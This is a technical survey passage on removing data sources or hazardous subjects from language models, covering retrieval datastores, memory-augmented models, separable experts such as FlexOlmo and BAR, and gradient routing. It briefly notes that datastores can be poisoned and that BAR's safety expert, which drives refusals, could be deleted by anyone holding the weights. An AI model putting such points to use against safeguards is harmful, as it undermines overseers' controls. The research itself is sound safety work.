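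Min and colleagues tested removal with the seven Harry Potter novels. They measured the model's perplexity on each novel using a datastore of about a billion tokens from other books, with and without the other six novels. Perplexity averaged 12.9 with the other six and 16.5 without them. It was 17.4 with no datastore at all, so ordinary books help a little. Exclusion here should be judged against 16.5, since that is the perplexity of a system that was never given the novels.

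Sorting the training data by licence keeps out the publisher's copy of a text but not every copy. The weights were trained on Hacker News discussions and public code, either of which could quote a novel, so the model might still reproduce passages from the novel after it is excluded from the database.

Keeping the source in a datastore lets a provider serve many customers from one set of weights, giving each a different datastore without further training. The provider can also release the weights and withhold the datastore, although outsiders could recover some of the same knowledge with a search tool. However, Min and colleagues point out that the system can still copy protected text from the datastore and that its owner may still need permission to use that text. Anyone who can add documents to the datastore may also be able to plant malicious ones.

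### Why ordinary retrieval separates nothing

SILO's guarantee depends on keeping the source out of the weights. Most systems that retrieve documents use a general-purpose model, which may well have been trained on the same documents. Suppose the weights in the example had learned from the newsletter and gave "bats" a probability of 0.6. The final probability would be 0.65 with the newsletter in the datastore and 0.45 after its deletion. The developer could truthfully claim *no lookup*, but most of the original probability would remain because the weights had learned from the newsletter.

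An instruction to use only the retrieved documents can hide knowledge that remains in a model's weights. In *In RAG We Trust?*, Fasolino (2026) asked an 8-billion-parameter Llama model 37 questions about well-known subjects. The model answered 83.7% correctly with no documents and 77.6% with relevant ones, so its weights clearly held most of the facts already. When Fasolino gave it three irrelevant passages and told it to answer only from them, it declined to answer in all 147 runs. Somebody who saw only those runs might conclude that the model had never learned the facts. This was a small study of one model.

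### Leaving facts out of the training loss

In SILO, the weights learn nothing from the restricted text. Limited memory language models are meant to give up less by training on the whole document but storing its specific facts in a database. Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2025) introduced them in *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge* ("limited" later replaced "large" in the name).

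An annotating model finds facts in the training text that consist of an entity, a relation and a value, such as Napoleon, date of birth, 15 August 1769. GPT-4o marked up 1,000 documents, and smaller models trained on these marked up about 3 billion tokens of Wikipedia, producing a database of 54.6 million entries. The annotating model also inserts a database lookup into the text where each fact occurs, followed by the returned value.

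The language model then trains on this text with one change to the loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{t \notin M} \log p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

Here $M$ is the set of positions that hold returned values. Training does not penalize the model for failing to predict Napoleon's date of birth, so the model gains little by storing the date in its weights. Training does penalize it for writing a bad lookup and for failing to use the returned date in the text that follows. After training, when the model needs a fact, it writes a lookup, and software inserts the value from the closest matching entry.

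A developer can make the model forget a fact by deleting its entry from the database. Zhao and colleagues tried this on TOFU, a benchmark of invented authors, with 5% of the data as the forget set. A statistical test found no significant difference between the resulting model and TOFU's model that never saw the forget set (p above 0.05), and the model's other abilities did not suffer. GUARD-IT failed a similar test with 5% of the authors excluded. A model can pass and still answer some questions about the missing authors correctly. According to *Scalable and Robust LLM Unlearning by Correcting Responses with Retrieved Exclusions* (2025), TOFU's model that never saw them gets a fair number right, probably because the invented authors resemble one another.

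Results on real facts are less clear-cut. The largest model, with 382 million parameters, correctly completed 58.1% of the statements in the T-REx test with its database and 38.5% with the database switched off. An ordinary model trained on the same text completed 52.0%. Some of the answers given without the database may be good guesses, and others may be facts that the annotating model missed. Zhao and colleagues accept that some factual knowledge remains in the weights.

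A more basic limit on excluding a source this way is that deleting a publisher's entries removes only the facts the model would have looked up, not the rest of the publisher's influence. Every document still trains the weights through its wording, its arguments and any facts that nobody marked. Even the marked values are part of the input while the model learns to predict what comes next. SILO's design does remove the publisher's influence, as long as the licence labels are right.

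### Co-LMLM

A lot of knowledge doesn't fit a fixed pattern of entity, relation and value. *Co-LMLM* (Feldman, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), the successor to these models, lets a fact be any short stretch of text. Instead of writing its query in words, the model produces a special token. The software uses the model's hidden state at that point as the query and inserts the closest stored fact.

To teach the model to search the database, the researchers pair each fact in the training text with a question it answers. Alongside the usual loss, training pushes the hidden state before a fact towards the hidden state for its question and away from those for other questions. The model learned to search well enough that the database could grow to 240 million entries from Wikipedia, and to 2.2 billion with general web text included. Each entry links to its source document, so a developer could find and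 delete everything taken from one publisher.

The best version, which has 360 million parameters, scored 21.7 on SimpleQA Verified, a set of difficult factual questions, while an ordinary model trained on the same text scored 1.3. Feldman and colleagues note that 21.7 is in line with GPT-4o mini's score and higher than Claude Sonnet 4.5's. Those models are far larger, but the benchmark is meant to measure what a model can recall from its weights, so a model with a database has an advantage.

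The scores with the database switched off are more relevant to exclusion. On SimpleQA Verified, the score fell from 21.7 to 0.5. On T-REx, it fell to 33.3, well below the ordinary model's 50.5. But on PopQA, which covers lesser-known people and things, the model scored 17.3 without its database, close to the ordinary model's 18.9. For the 135-million-parameter versions, the scores were 15.4 and 15.2. Both models may be guessing, or the database model's weights may hold nearly as many of these facts as ordinary training would have stored, and this test can't distinguish between the two explanations.

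### What survives a deletion

If a model still gives the right answer after a developer deletes a fact, the answer could come from the weights or from something else in the database. Raeesi and Roed (2026) separated the two in *Auditing Forgetting in Limited Memory Language Models*, published in July 2026. They put the same questions to Zhao and colleagues' 382-million-parameter model in three conditions:

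- **Full:** the fact is in the database and the model can look it up.
- **Deleted, retrieval on:** the fact is gone, but the model can still search the rest of the database.
- **Deleted, retrieval off:** the fact is gone and the model has to answer from its weights.

If the model answers correctly in the third condition, that suggests the answer came from its weights. If it answers correctly in the second condition but not in the third, the answer must have come from other database entries.

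Raeesi and Roed tested 2,038 facts, each with six wordings of the question, for a total of 12,228 deletions. For each fact, they removed its entry and every entry that stated the same fact under other names. A hundred of the facts came from the database released with the model. The rest came from twelve small databases about countries, politicians and sports, which they built in four designs meant to make deletion harder or easier.

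With retrieval off, the model gave the deleted answer in 0.11% of cases, or about 14 times. With retrieval on, the rate depended on what else was in the database:

| Database | Contents | Deleted answers recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Released | The model's own database | 0.7% |
| Base | Each fact once | 3.7% |
| Alias | Facts under alternative names | 6.2% |
| Collision | Base, plus similar facts with different answers | 7.2% |
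| Noise | Base, plus other entries with the same answer | 13.6% |

In one case, the researchers deleted the entry giving Washington, D.C. as the capital of the United States. In a Noise database, the search found a remaining entry giving Washington, D.C. as the seat of government of the "Government of United States", and the model output the correct answer. In the matching Collision database, the closest remaining entry gave the country's largest city, and the model output "New York City".

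The rates behind these averages vary widely. For direct questions about countries in the Noise design, the model recovered 45.6% of the deleted answers. It recovered none with the Noise database about politicians, but it had scored practically zero there even before the deletions, so there was almost nothing to recover. The 0.7% for the released database is four answers out of 600. The search settings probably also raised the rates, because the software returned the closest entry even when none was similar enough to the query. A system that returned nothing in such cases would give the model fewer chances to reach the right answer.

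The 0.11% should be treated with more caution, because Raeesi and Roed counted only exact matches. With retrieval off, the exact-match rate for one set of country questions was zero, yet the outputs contained on average 18% of the words in the right answers, so some may have included the answer along with other words. T-REx is more lenient, since it accepts the right word anywhere in the first five. That may explain part of the difference between the 0.11% and the 38.5% that Zhao and colleagues found with the database off. The audit shows that most of the exact answers that survived came through the database, where a developer can do something about them, but it doesn't prove that the weights hold no answers.

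If the goal is to exclude one publisher, recovering an answer from another publisher's entry is not a failure. But if the goal is to exclude a subject, every surviving entry that gives the answer is a leak, and matching names will not find them all. Raeesi and Roed suggest also deleting any entry whose vector is close to that of the deleted fact. This would catch more leaks, but it would presumably also delete some harmless entries.

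The databases themselves seem to delete records reliably. In *Ghost Echoes*, Mukkuzhi, Uwayisenga and colleagues (2026) deleted records from five common vector databases, and none reappeared in search results across 270 trials. The researchers also argue that deleted records leave a trace. Many of these databases link each record to its neighbours to speed up searches, and deleting a record does not restore the links that would exist if nobody had ever added it.

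That is true of the design, but the evidence that leftover links affect search results is weak. The experiment compared the top five results before and after deleting the top one, which changes the list regardless of the links. The control deleted a record outside the top five, which normally leaves the list unchanged. Rebuilding the whole index did not remove the effect, which suggests that leftover links were not the cause. A careful developer can still rebuild the index as a precaution.

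### What belongs in a database

Khandelwal and colleagues found that nearest-neighbour retrieval helps most with facts, names and sentences that closely repeat something in the datastore. It can even look like a replacement for training. Their model trained on 100 million tokens, with a datastore of 3 billion, reached a perplexity of 13.7 on Wikipedia, which was better than the 15.2 reached by the same kind of model trained on all 3 billion.

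A datastore can improve a model's text prediction without improving its reasoning. In *Great Memory, Shallow Reasoning*, Geng, Zhao and Rush (2024) gave three open models a datastore built from about 3,900 mathematics textbooks. All three got better at predicting mathematical text. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, Llama 2's score fell from 14.8 to 13.5, and the other two models' scores barely changed.

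Poor retrieval was only part of the problem. Geng and colleagues also tested a setup in which the right answer was always among the retrieved neighbours. On HotpotQA, where a question usually requires facts from two places, this raised Llama 3's score from 25.1 to only 49.9. One question asked for an actor who starred in *Stargate SG-1* and also appeared in *Twin Peaks*. In the normal setup, the search returned actors from the first series and never combined the two facts. Retrieval into the prompt may do better, since the model can read both passages together. The models tested were also old, with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Still, giving a model a datastore of worked solutions is not equivalent to training it on them.

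A database suits material that people already look up and cite, such as court decisions, patient records, news archives and reference tables. The developer can trace an answer to an entry and delete that entry when a licence ends. But Geng and colleagues needed 44 gigabytes of storage to index 2.2 gigabytes of text, and Min and colleagues found both retrieval methods they tested considerably slower than the model alone.

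A database doesn't suit skills, writing style or habits of reasoning, because no single entry contains them. SILO's gains on Harry Potter are at most a weak exception. The examples Min and colleagues give are the name "Azkaban" and a recurring jet of "green light", which are closer to facts about the novels than to a way of writing.

This is a serious gap for hazardous subjects. A developer could keep details of particular pathogens in a restricted database, but the ability to plan an experiment would stay in the weights, along with everything else the model learned from biology papers. Keeping all those papers out of training would avoid this, but authorised users would lose the skill too. To give some users a skill and withhold it from others, a developer has to train weights on the source and make those weights removable.

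## Can each source be given its own removable expert?

The surest way to make weights removable is to train a separate set on each part of the data. In *Machine Unlearning*, Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019) did this with whole models to honour deletion requests exactly, which means meeting the never-saw standard with $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ both zero.

Their method, SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training), divides the data into shards and trains one model on each. In the simplest version, the models answer by majority vote. If someone asks for a record to be deleted, the developer retrains only the model whose shard contained it. Each model also receives its shard in slices, and the developer saves the weights before each new slice, so retraining can start from the last copy that had not seen the record. A developer in a hurry could drop the affected model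 from the vote, which would exclude its whole shard at once. (Voting among separately trained models can also limit the damage from a poisoned source.)

Each model learns from only a fraction of the data, which can reduce accuracy. With 20 shards of 50 slices each, SISA handled eight deletion requests on a set of shopping records 4.63 times as fast as full retraining, and accuracy fell by less than 2 percentage points. On ImageNet, a much harder image-recognition task, it handled 39 requests only 1.36 times as fast, and accuracy fell by about 19 points. Starting every model from the same pretrained network reduced that loss to about 2 points. But all the models then share whatever the pretrained network learned, and retraining one shard doesn't remove it.

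### From separate models to separate experts

*DEMix Layers* (2021) applies the same idea inside a single language model. Each feed-forward layer has one expert for each of eight kinds of text, such as legal, medical and Reddit text. During training, only the expert that matches a document's label processes that document. All the documents still train the same attention weights and token embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens when they enter the network).

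The researchers switched off one expert at a time and compared the result with a model retrained without that expert's kind of text. On that text, switching off the expert raised average perplexity from 18.2 to 28.5, about 83% of the way to the retrained model's 30.6.

That average combines errors in both directions. On Reddit text, the model with its expert switched off predicted better than the retrained one (47.8 against 51.3), perhaps because the shared weights were also trained on Reddit. On news, it predicted worse (26.7 against 25.0). The researchers warn that switching off an expert can't guarantee forgetting, because of the shared weights.

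*Branch-Train-Merge* (2022) avoids shared weights by training a separate, complete language model on each kind of text. Each model starts as a copy of a *seed model*. To answer, the system blends the models' predictions, giving more weight to models that have better predicted the text so far. Removing a model is guaranteed to remove its text's influence on the system only if the seed model never trained on that text.

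The experiments are consistent with this condition. When the seed model had trained on all eight kinds of text, removing the relevant model raised average perplexity from 17.2 to 26.6. When the seed model had trained only on Wikipedia, perplexity rose from 17.7 to 29.6. Perplexity probably rose less in the first case because the seed model had retained some of the removed text.

Branch-Train-Merge also gives a reason to divide data by origin. When the researchers split the same data into eight random parts, perplexity was 23.0, compared with 17.2 when they split it by origin. One model per source therefore seems to work better for language than SISA's arbitrary shards.

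Running several complete models for every answer takes a lot of compute. *Branch-Train-MiX* (2024) reduces this by combining the separate models into one mixture of experts. It averages their attention weights and then fine-tunes the merged model. The fine-tuning is a problem for exclusion because it uses everybody's data, so every source can influence every part of the network. It also requires owners to pool data that they may not be allowed to share.

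### How FlexOlmo works

Shi and colleagues designed FlexOlmo so that nobody has to train the merged model on everyone's data:

1. A developer trains an ordinary language model on public text and gives every data owner a copy. In the main experiment, this model had 7 billion parameters and trained on a trillion tokens.
2. Each owner builds a mixture with two experts, both of which start as copies of the public model's feed-forward layers. The owner freezes one expert and the attention weights, then trains the other expert on the private data.
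3. The owner also trains a *router row* for the new expert, a list of numbers that the router uses to score how well a token suits it. The row starts as the average of vectors that a separate model computes from a sample of the owner's documents. The public expert's row stays frozen.
4. The developer collects the trained experts and their rows, places the experts side by side, and stacks the rows into one router. The merged model needs no further training.
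5. To exclude a source, the developer deletes its expert and its row.

Each expert learns to work alongside the same frozen public model, so the experts remain compatible even though their owners never see each other's experts. In a smaller version with four experts, the merged model averaged 46.7 on 24 tasks, compared with 38.8 without this coordinated training.

For a token with hidden state $\mathbf{x}$, the router gives expert $i$ the score

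$$s_i = \mathbf{r}_i \cdot \mathbf{x} + b_i$$

where $\mathbf{r}_i$ is the expert's router row and $b_i$ is a fixed adjustment, which is negative for every expert except the public one. The router turns the scores into weights by dividing each $e^{s_i}$ by their sum. Suppose that a token in a football report scores 1 for the public expert, 2 for the news expert and 0 for the code expert. The three exponentials are 2.72, 7.39 and 1, which add up to 11.11:

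| Expert | Score | Weight | Weight without the news expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 1 | 0.24 | 0.73 |
| News | 2 | 0.67 | none |
| Code | 0 | 0.09 | 0.27 |

The deletion divides the news expert's weight between the public and code experts in proportion to their own weights, so the public expert still has about 2.7 times the weight of the code expert. The full model uses four of its eight experts for each token, so deleting one of the chosen four also brings in the expert with the next-highest score. Later layers then receive different inputs, which changes their expert scores too.

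The negative adjustment, $b_i$, compensates for a gap in the training. The news expert's row is trained only to distinguish news from public web text, never on computer code, so it may give high scores to anything that doesn't look like ordinary web text, including code. If $b_i$ is −0.5 and the public expert scores 1, the news expert needs an unadjusted score above 1.5 to beat it, which it should reach mainly on text close to its own data. Removing the adjustment lowered the average on the 24 tasks modestly, from 46.7 to 45.8.

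### What the experts add

The full version of FlexOlmo has 37 billion parameters and seven experts besides the public one, one each for news, creative writing, code, academic papers, educational text, mathematics and Reddit. Shi and colleagues assembled the datasets for these seven from sources they could obtain, as stand-ins for private data. Each expert trained on 50 billion tokens.

Across 31 tasks, the merged model averaged 52.4 and the public model 42.4, a relative gain of about 24%, well below the 41% in the paper's abstract. Blending two complete models for each answer, as in Branch-Train-Merge, gave 47.6. Much of FlexOlmo's gain came from subjects that the public model had barely learned. The mathematics score rose from 8.2 to 48.5, and the coding score from 1.1 to 17.2. A removable expert can therefore hold most of a skill such as solving mathematics problems, which a database of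 worked solutions could not provide.

Keeping the sources apart lowers performance somewhat. In the four-expert version, an ordinary mixture trained on the same data without restrictions averaged 51.5, against 47.8 for the best version of FlexOlmo, but it used about twice as much computation. With the same computation as FlexOlmo and half the data, the ordinary mixture averaged 46.3.

Shi and colleagues tested exclusion by removing the news expert. The model became worse at writing news and stayed about the same at most other tasks. This shows that removing one expert does not break the rest of the model. It is little evidence that the model lost the articles' content, because a second language model graded the writing for journalistic quality, coherence and fluency, not for facts that only the articles contained. The public model alone already scored 76.0 on this task, and the full merged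 model scored 80.7, so the news expert could not have made much difference to the score. Removing the mathematics expert would have been a more demanding test.

They also checked whether somebody with the weights could extract an owner's documents. They took the first 32 tokens of each of 10,000 mathematics documents and had the model continue each one ten times. A document counted as extracted if any continuation was at least 90% similar to the original. The rates were:

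- 0.1% for the public model, which had not trained on the mathematics data
- 1.6% for a separate model trained on that data
- 0.7% for the merged model with the mathematics expert included

The 0.1% seems to come from documents whose openings leave only one natural continuation. To check the method, Shi and colleagues overtrained a model on a small dataset and extracted 60% of its documents. Including the expert exposes a small but nonzero share of the data, and they recommend that owners of sensitive data use differentially private training, which limits how much the expert can learn from any one record. They did not report a rate for the merged model with the mathematics expert removed. It should be close to 0.1%, provided the rest of the model is independent of the mathematics data.

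### Is the removal complete?

Shi and colleagues required a design in which removing an expert "guarantees complete removal of its associated data". The basic version of FlexOlmo meets this requirement because training on the news articles changed only the news expert and its router row. Deleting both leaves exactly the model that the developer would have built if the news owner had never taken part. DEMix can't guarantee this, because its attention weights learn from every source.

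After merging the experts, the developer can optionally improve the router by training all its rows on public text, but this weakens the guarantee. To choose some of that text, Shi and colleagues train a classifier for each owner to tell the private data from public documents, then pick the public documents most like the private data. All the experts are present during the router training, so if the news expert handles a token well, the training may lower the code expert's score for similar tokens. That change remains after the developer deletes the news expert.

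The leftover influence is probably small, because the router has only about a million of the model's 37 billion parameters and so has little room to store articles. But the model is no longer identical to one that the news owner never joined. A developer who needs an exact guarantee can skip the extra tuning step, but skipping it lowers the average score from 52.4 to 51.3. The developer can instead repeat the tuning for each combination of sources, leaving out the excluded owner's expert and the documents chosen for that owner. Seven private sources make 128 combinations, and the tuning took 5 billion tokens each time.

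Overlap between the datasets is a separate problem that affects even the basic version. The public corpus is web text from which a classifier removed news and creative writing. Any news article the classifier missed, and any blog post that quotes a news article, helped train the public model. The private sets may overlap too, since educational texts discuss academic papers and Reddit users paste in news stories. Shi and colleagues designed the sets to be disjoint, but the same information can still appear in documents from different sets.

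The Reddit expert's training data may include material from other sources. Shi and colleagues used GPT-4o mini to rewrite the Reddit posts as multiple-choice questions and answers, so the expert also learned from whatever GPT-4o mini added, which could have come from any document in that model's own training data. Deleting the Reddit expert removes this material along with the posts, but deleting the news expert does not remove any news that reached the Reddit expert through GPT-4o mini.

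This overlap is acceptable for excluding a source, but not for excluding a subject. In FlexOlmo, knowledge of real viruses could be in the academic, educational, Reddit and public experts, and removing all four would leave very little of the model. Roland and colleagues therefore divide their modules by subject.

FlexOlmo can drop its entire news collection, but it can't drop one newspaper unless that newspaper has its own expert. Each expert adds about 4.3 billion parameters, so giving a thousand publishers one each would add more than 4 trillion. A developer could instead train one expert per group of publishers and, when a publisher withdraws, retrain only its group's expert without that publisher's articles. This applies SISA's method to experts, but removal is no longer immediate.

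### Are ordinary mixtures of experts already separable?

Most large models now use mixtures of experts, so it would be convenient if developers could exclude sources or subjects from them without special training. Routing patterns give little support for this, since most experts in gpt-oss-20b process text from all parts of the corpus. But routing patterns are only indirect evidence, and a more direct test is to switch off the experts that seem to handle a subject and see what the model loses.

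Salomone, Gandhi and Asaria (2026), in *How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?*, ran such a test on Command A+, an open model with 218 billion parameters. They chose a family of 16 experts for each of six areas (Arabic, Chinese, Spanish, mathematics, code and general reasoning), and fixed the families and criteria in advance. A family counted as a module if switching it off harmed performance in its own area more than switching off 16 random experts did, and harmed performance in any related area at most a third as much.

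The Arabic, Spanish and mathematics families all passed on the measured effects alone, but only Arabic still passed when Salomone and colleagues allowed for statistical uncertainty. Switching off the Arabic family raised the loss on Arabic text by 1.80, which took perplexity from 8.2 to 49. The largest side effect was an increase of 0.43 in the loss on English. Switching off the Spanish family raised the loss by 1.29 on Spanish and by 0.43 on Arabic, almost exactly a third as much, and Spanish passed by only 0.002.

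The results for skills depended on the measure. Switching off the mathematics family lowered accuracy by 16 points on mathematics problems and by 11 points on general academic questions, so those experts were not used for mathematics alone. Switching off the code family made code text harder to predict but did not change the share of programming problems the model solved. These accuracy tests were small, with 25 to 80 questions each, and the language results are firmer. The researchers reached the same overall conclusion when they repeated the tests on a full-precision copy of the model.

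The count comes from only one model, and the researchers don't claim it would be the same in others. Arabic is also an unusually easy case because its script and vocabulary set it apart from most other text, while two English-language newspapers differ far less from each other.

Redundancy among experts makes it harder to remove a source by deleting its expert. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) reports that in OLMoE, which uses eight experts per token in each layer, removing seven of those eight at a layer in the first part of the network raised the loss by less than 0.083 on average. The last layer was much more sensitive. An expert can therefore contribute to an answer without being necessary for it, so deleting it may have no effect.

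Individual facts also seem to be scattered across experts. In *Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency*, Bandarkar, Ansell and Cohn (2026) asked two models the same factual questions in up to 42 languages. For each question, they looked for experts that were more active in the languages where the model answered correctly. They then switched off those experts, about 20 out of some 6,000, and asked again.

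With the method's chosen experts switched off, GLM-4.5-Air lost 48.0% of its correct answers and Qwen3-30B-A3B lost 35.5%. They lost only about 5% when the same number of random experts were switched off, so the method finds experts that matter for a particular fact. But GLM lost the answer in every language for only 69 of 381 questions. The test also covered only facts that the models failed to recall in some languages, and facts they recalled more reliably were harder to remove.

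Most of the experts identified for one question were unique to that question, so an archive with thousands of facts would probably involve experts throughout the network, many of which are also used for other sources. Retraining could change this. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) tries to move hazardous knowledge in already trained models into new experts that a developer can remove.

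### Training experts to form groups

FlexOlmo needs someone to label the data before training. In *EMO*, Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026) train a mixture whose experts form groups without labels, using only document boundaries. They reason that tokens in one document usually concern the same subject, so they should use the same experts.

For each training document, the router averages its expert scores over all the tokens and uses them to select a pool of experts. It then selects each token's eight experts from that pool. The pool size varies randomly between documents so that the model learns to work with pools of different sizes.

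Ordinary load balancing would work against keeping each document to a few experts, so Wang and colleagues balance the use of experts over a much larger set of documents. A medical document can then use only a few experts, as long as other documents use the rest.

They trained a model with 14 billion parameters, of which it uses 1 billion for each token, on a trillion tokens. For each subject in a test, they kept only the experts that the router used most on a few sample questions:

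| Experts kept | Points lost by EMO | Points lost by an ordinary mixture |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | about 1 | about 10 |
| 12.5% | about 3 | about 15 |

With all its experts, EMO scored about the same as the ordinary mixture on most tests and slightly lower on school-level mathematics (12.0 against 13.9).

The table shows that a small group of experts is enough to answer questions about a subject, which is useful for saving memory. Excluding a subject, however, requires that the model can't answer without that group. Even if a quarter of the experts can handle biology nearly as well as the full model, the other three quarters might still handle it fairly well. Finding out would require deleting the biology group and testing the remaining experts on biology.

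Even if that worked, EMO would be better suited to removing subjects than sources. A newspaper's football reports and its budget coverage would probably use different pools, and each pool would also learn from other newspapers. EMO's attention weights and one always-active expert learn from every document.

### When the shared weights have to change

FlexOlmo's guarantee depends on freezing the attention weights. In *Train Separately, Merge Together* (April 2026), Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues found that freezing them doesn't work well for *post-training*, the later stages that turn a text predictor into an assistant. Their method, BAR, gives a finished 7-billion-parameter assistant separate experts for mathematics, code, tool use and safety.

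When the researchers froze everything except the new expert, the model scored 20.3 on tool use, barely above the 19.6 it scored without any training on tools. Calling a tool requires special tokens that the original model had never used, and the frozen embeddings could not adapt to them. Once the researchers let the embeddings and the output layer change, the score rose to 46.4. During reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for correct answers, the attention weights also had to change. With them frozen, the mathematics expert made no progress.

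BAR therefore unfreezes more of the shared weights at each stage. This gives each expert its own version of those weights, and the developer averages the versions when merging the experts. Finally, the developer trains the router on examples from every field. The merged model averaged 49.1 over seven categories of tasks, close to the 50.5 scored by a single model retrained on everything. It is also easy to update. Replacing the code expert with a newer one raised the coding score from 33.4 to 49.9, and no other category changed by more than 2 points.

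Deleting the mathematics expert doesn't fully exclude its data, because the averaged attention weights still contain that expert's share and the router still reflects its training on mathematics examples. Morrison and colleagues built BAR to reduce the compute needed for updates, and they don't claim that it removes data completely.

Adding their safety expert increased the model's safety score from 74.9 to 94.0, which suggests that much of the model's ability to refuse harmful requests depends on that expert. Anyone with the weights could delete it as easily as a developer could delete a news expert.

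A developer can reverse an average, though, if they keep each expert's version of the shared weights. Fanì and Ersoy (2026), in *Training-Free Dynamic Upcycling of Expert Language Models*, use this to remove experts from a merged model. If $\bar\theta$ is the average over $D$ experts and $\theta_d$ is the version to remove, the average of the rest is

$$\bar\theta_{\text{new}} = \frac{D\,\bar\theta - \theta_d}{D-1}$$

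Suppose three experts have values of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.9 for the same attention weight. The merged model uses their average, 0.5. Removing the third expert gives (3 × 0.5 − 0.9) / 2 = 0.3, the average of 0.2 and 0.4.

Fanì and Ersoy's router is also reversible, because they calculate it with a formula instead of training it step by step. The formula uses sums over the hidden states of all the sample documents, so the developer can subtract the contribution of one source's documents and recalculate the router. They describe the result as perfect unlearning.

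Removing an expert fully excludes its source only if the seed model, from which all the experts start, was not trained on that text. The hidden states of the remaining documents were also computed with attention weights that included the removed expert's share. To get an exact result, the developer has to rerun those documents through the corrected model and recompute the sums. This takes much less computation than retraining, but a provider would have to do it in advance for every combination of sources it wanted to offer.

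## Can hazardous subjects be confined to removable modules during pretraining?

To build a removable module for a subject such as virology, a developer has to find the virology text in every source and direct it to the module during *pretraining*, the long first stage in which a model learns from its text corpus. This requires labeling every document, and nobody can label a whole corpus perfectly. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) cites a classifier for hazardous biology that finds 98% of the hazardous documents, but only 44% of the documents it flags are hazardous. A stricter classifier would flag fewer harmless documents but miss more hazardous ones.

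### Choosing which weights a document may change

Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues introduced a method called gradient routing in *Gradient Routing* (2024). In ordinary training, any document can change any weight. With gradient routing, a document's label determines which weights it may change. The whole network still helps to predict the document's text, but the training program multiplies parts of the gradient by numbers chosen for that kind of document. In the simplest version, document $d$ changes weight $w$ by

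$$\Delta w = -\eta\,\alpha_w(d)\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(d)}{\partial w}$$

where $\eta$ is the size of the training step and $\alpha_w(d)$ is the multiplier. If $\alpha_w(d)$ is 1 for every weight, this is ordinary training. To route virology to a module, the developer sets the multiplier for virology documents to 1 in the module and 0 everywhere else.

Cloud and colleagues tried this on a 28-million-parameter model trained on children's stories. The forget set was every story that mentioned forests, trees or woodland, about a fifth of the data. They added extra neurons to some layers, routed selected words in the forest stories to those neurons, and deleted the neurons after training. A few steps of fine-tuning on other stories repaired some of the damage from the deletion.

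Data filtering was the most resistant to relearning when every forest story had a label, but gradient routing removed more than filtering did when some labels were missing. With half the forest stories labelled, gradient routing raised the loss on forest stories by about 0.5 and filtering raised it by about 0.3, according to *Gradient routing is better than pretraining filtering* (Nardo, 2025). Gradient routing also made the model worse at the other stories, and the damage grew with the amount of text routed.

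### Absorption

It is easy to see why filtering suffers from missing labels, since an unlabelled forest story goes into training like any other story. But gradient routing also lets unlabelled stories change the whole network. Cloud and colleagues explain its advantage by what they call *absorption*:

1. The labelled stories teach the extra neurons something useful for forest stories in general.
2. Those neurons also take part when the model predicts an unlabelled forest story, so its errors are smaller.
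3. Smaller errors produce smaller updates, so the rest of the network has less reason to learn the same thing.

The factor of $(1-p)$ in the gradient makes the third step plausible. Suppose the rest of the network alone would give the right word a probability of 0.1, which makes the factor 0.9. If the extra neurons raise the probability to 0.8, the factor falls to 0.2, and the gradient that trains every other weight to predict that word shrinks too.

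For comparison, Cloud and colleagues tested DEMix, which gives each kind of text its own expert. The forest expert isn't used to predict unlabelled stories, so it can't learn from them. When they deleted that expert, the model predicted forest stories better unless every forest story had been labelled. The other expert had learned from far more text, including the unlabelled forest stories.

Absorption also seems to work when the labels cover only a narrow part of a subject. In a model with 0.7 billion parameters, Cloud and colleagues routed 20 tokens, such as "virus", "RNA" and "vaccine", to a small group of neurons. They deleted those neurons, fine-tuned the model briefly on general text, and then trained it for 20 steps on two biology documents to test whether the knowledge would return. Afterward, the loss was 0.182 above its original level on biology text and 0.032 above it on general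 text. Leaving the 20 tokens out of the calculation barely changed the biology figure (0.171), so the model had also become worse at predicting other words in biology text.

However, before the repair, the deletion had raised the loss by about 1.7 on biology and 1.9 on general text, so the deleted neurons were also important for predicting general text.

Nardo argues that a model has no reason to store hazardous facts twice if it can always use the copy in the designated neurons and there are enough of those neurons to hold the facts. A commenter on the essay objected that gradients passing back through the designated neurons also train the earlier layers, which could pick up the same knowledge. The original method was open to this problem because it masked only some layers.

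### Selective gradient masking

Shilov and colleagues closed that gap for labelled text with selective gradient masking (SGTM), which covers every layer. They set aside some attention heads and feed-forward neurons in each layer as *forget weights*. All the others are *retain weights*. Three rules govern training:

| Training text | Weights used to predict it | Weights it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as the hazardous subject | All | Forget weights only |
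| Confidently labelled as something else | Retain weights only | Retain weights only |
| Unlabelled or uncertain | All | All |

The rule for confidently labelled general text trains the model to work without the forget weights, which the developer sets to zero after training. SGTM also computes the whole gradient before discarding the unwanted parts, whereas the original method blocked gradients during backpropagation, which distorted the updates to other weights.

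For their main test, Shilov and colleagues trained a 254-million-parameter model on 3.7 billion tokens of English Wikipedia and chose biology as the subject to remove. They took the topic labels from Wikipedia's classifier, so the labels contained realistic mistakes. Biology made up 3.7% of the text. In each layer, the forget weights were one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 neurons. The researchers compared SGTM with a weak filter, which dropped only biology articles, and a strict filter, which also dropped medicine, chemistry and environmental science.

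They converted each loss into a compute penalty. A 10% penalty on a subject means an ordinary model would have reached the same loss with 10% less compute.

| Method | Biology | Medicine, chemistry, environment | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGTM | 99% | 38% | about 5–6% |
| Weak filter | 95% | 7% | −10% |
| Strict filter | 96% | 67% | −15% |

The filters have negative penalties on general knowledge because the researchers kept the total compute the same, so the filtered models trained more on general articles. SGTM removed slightly more biology knowledge than either filter, but it made the model moderately worse at neighbouring subjects. Some loss of this kind is unavoidable when subjects are *entangled*, meaning that they rely on the same knowledge. Even the weak filter, which kept every medical and chemistry article, made the model worse at those subjects.

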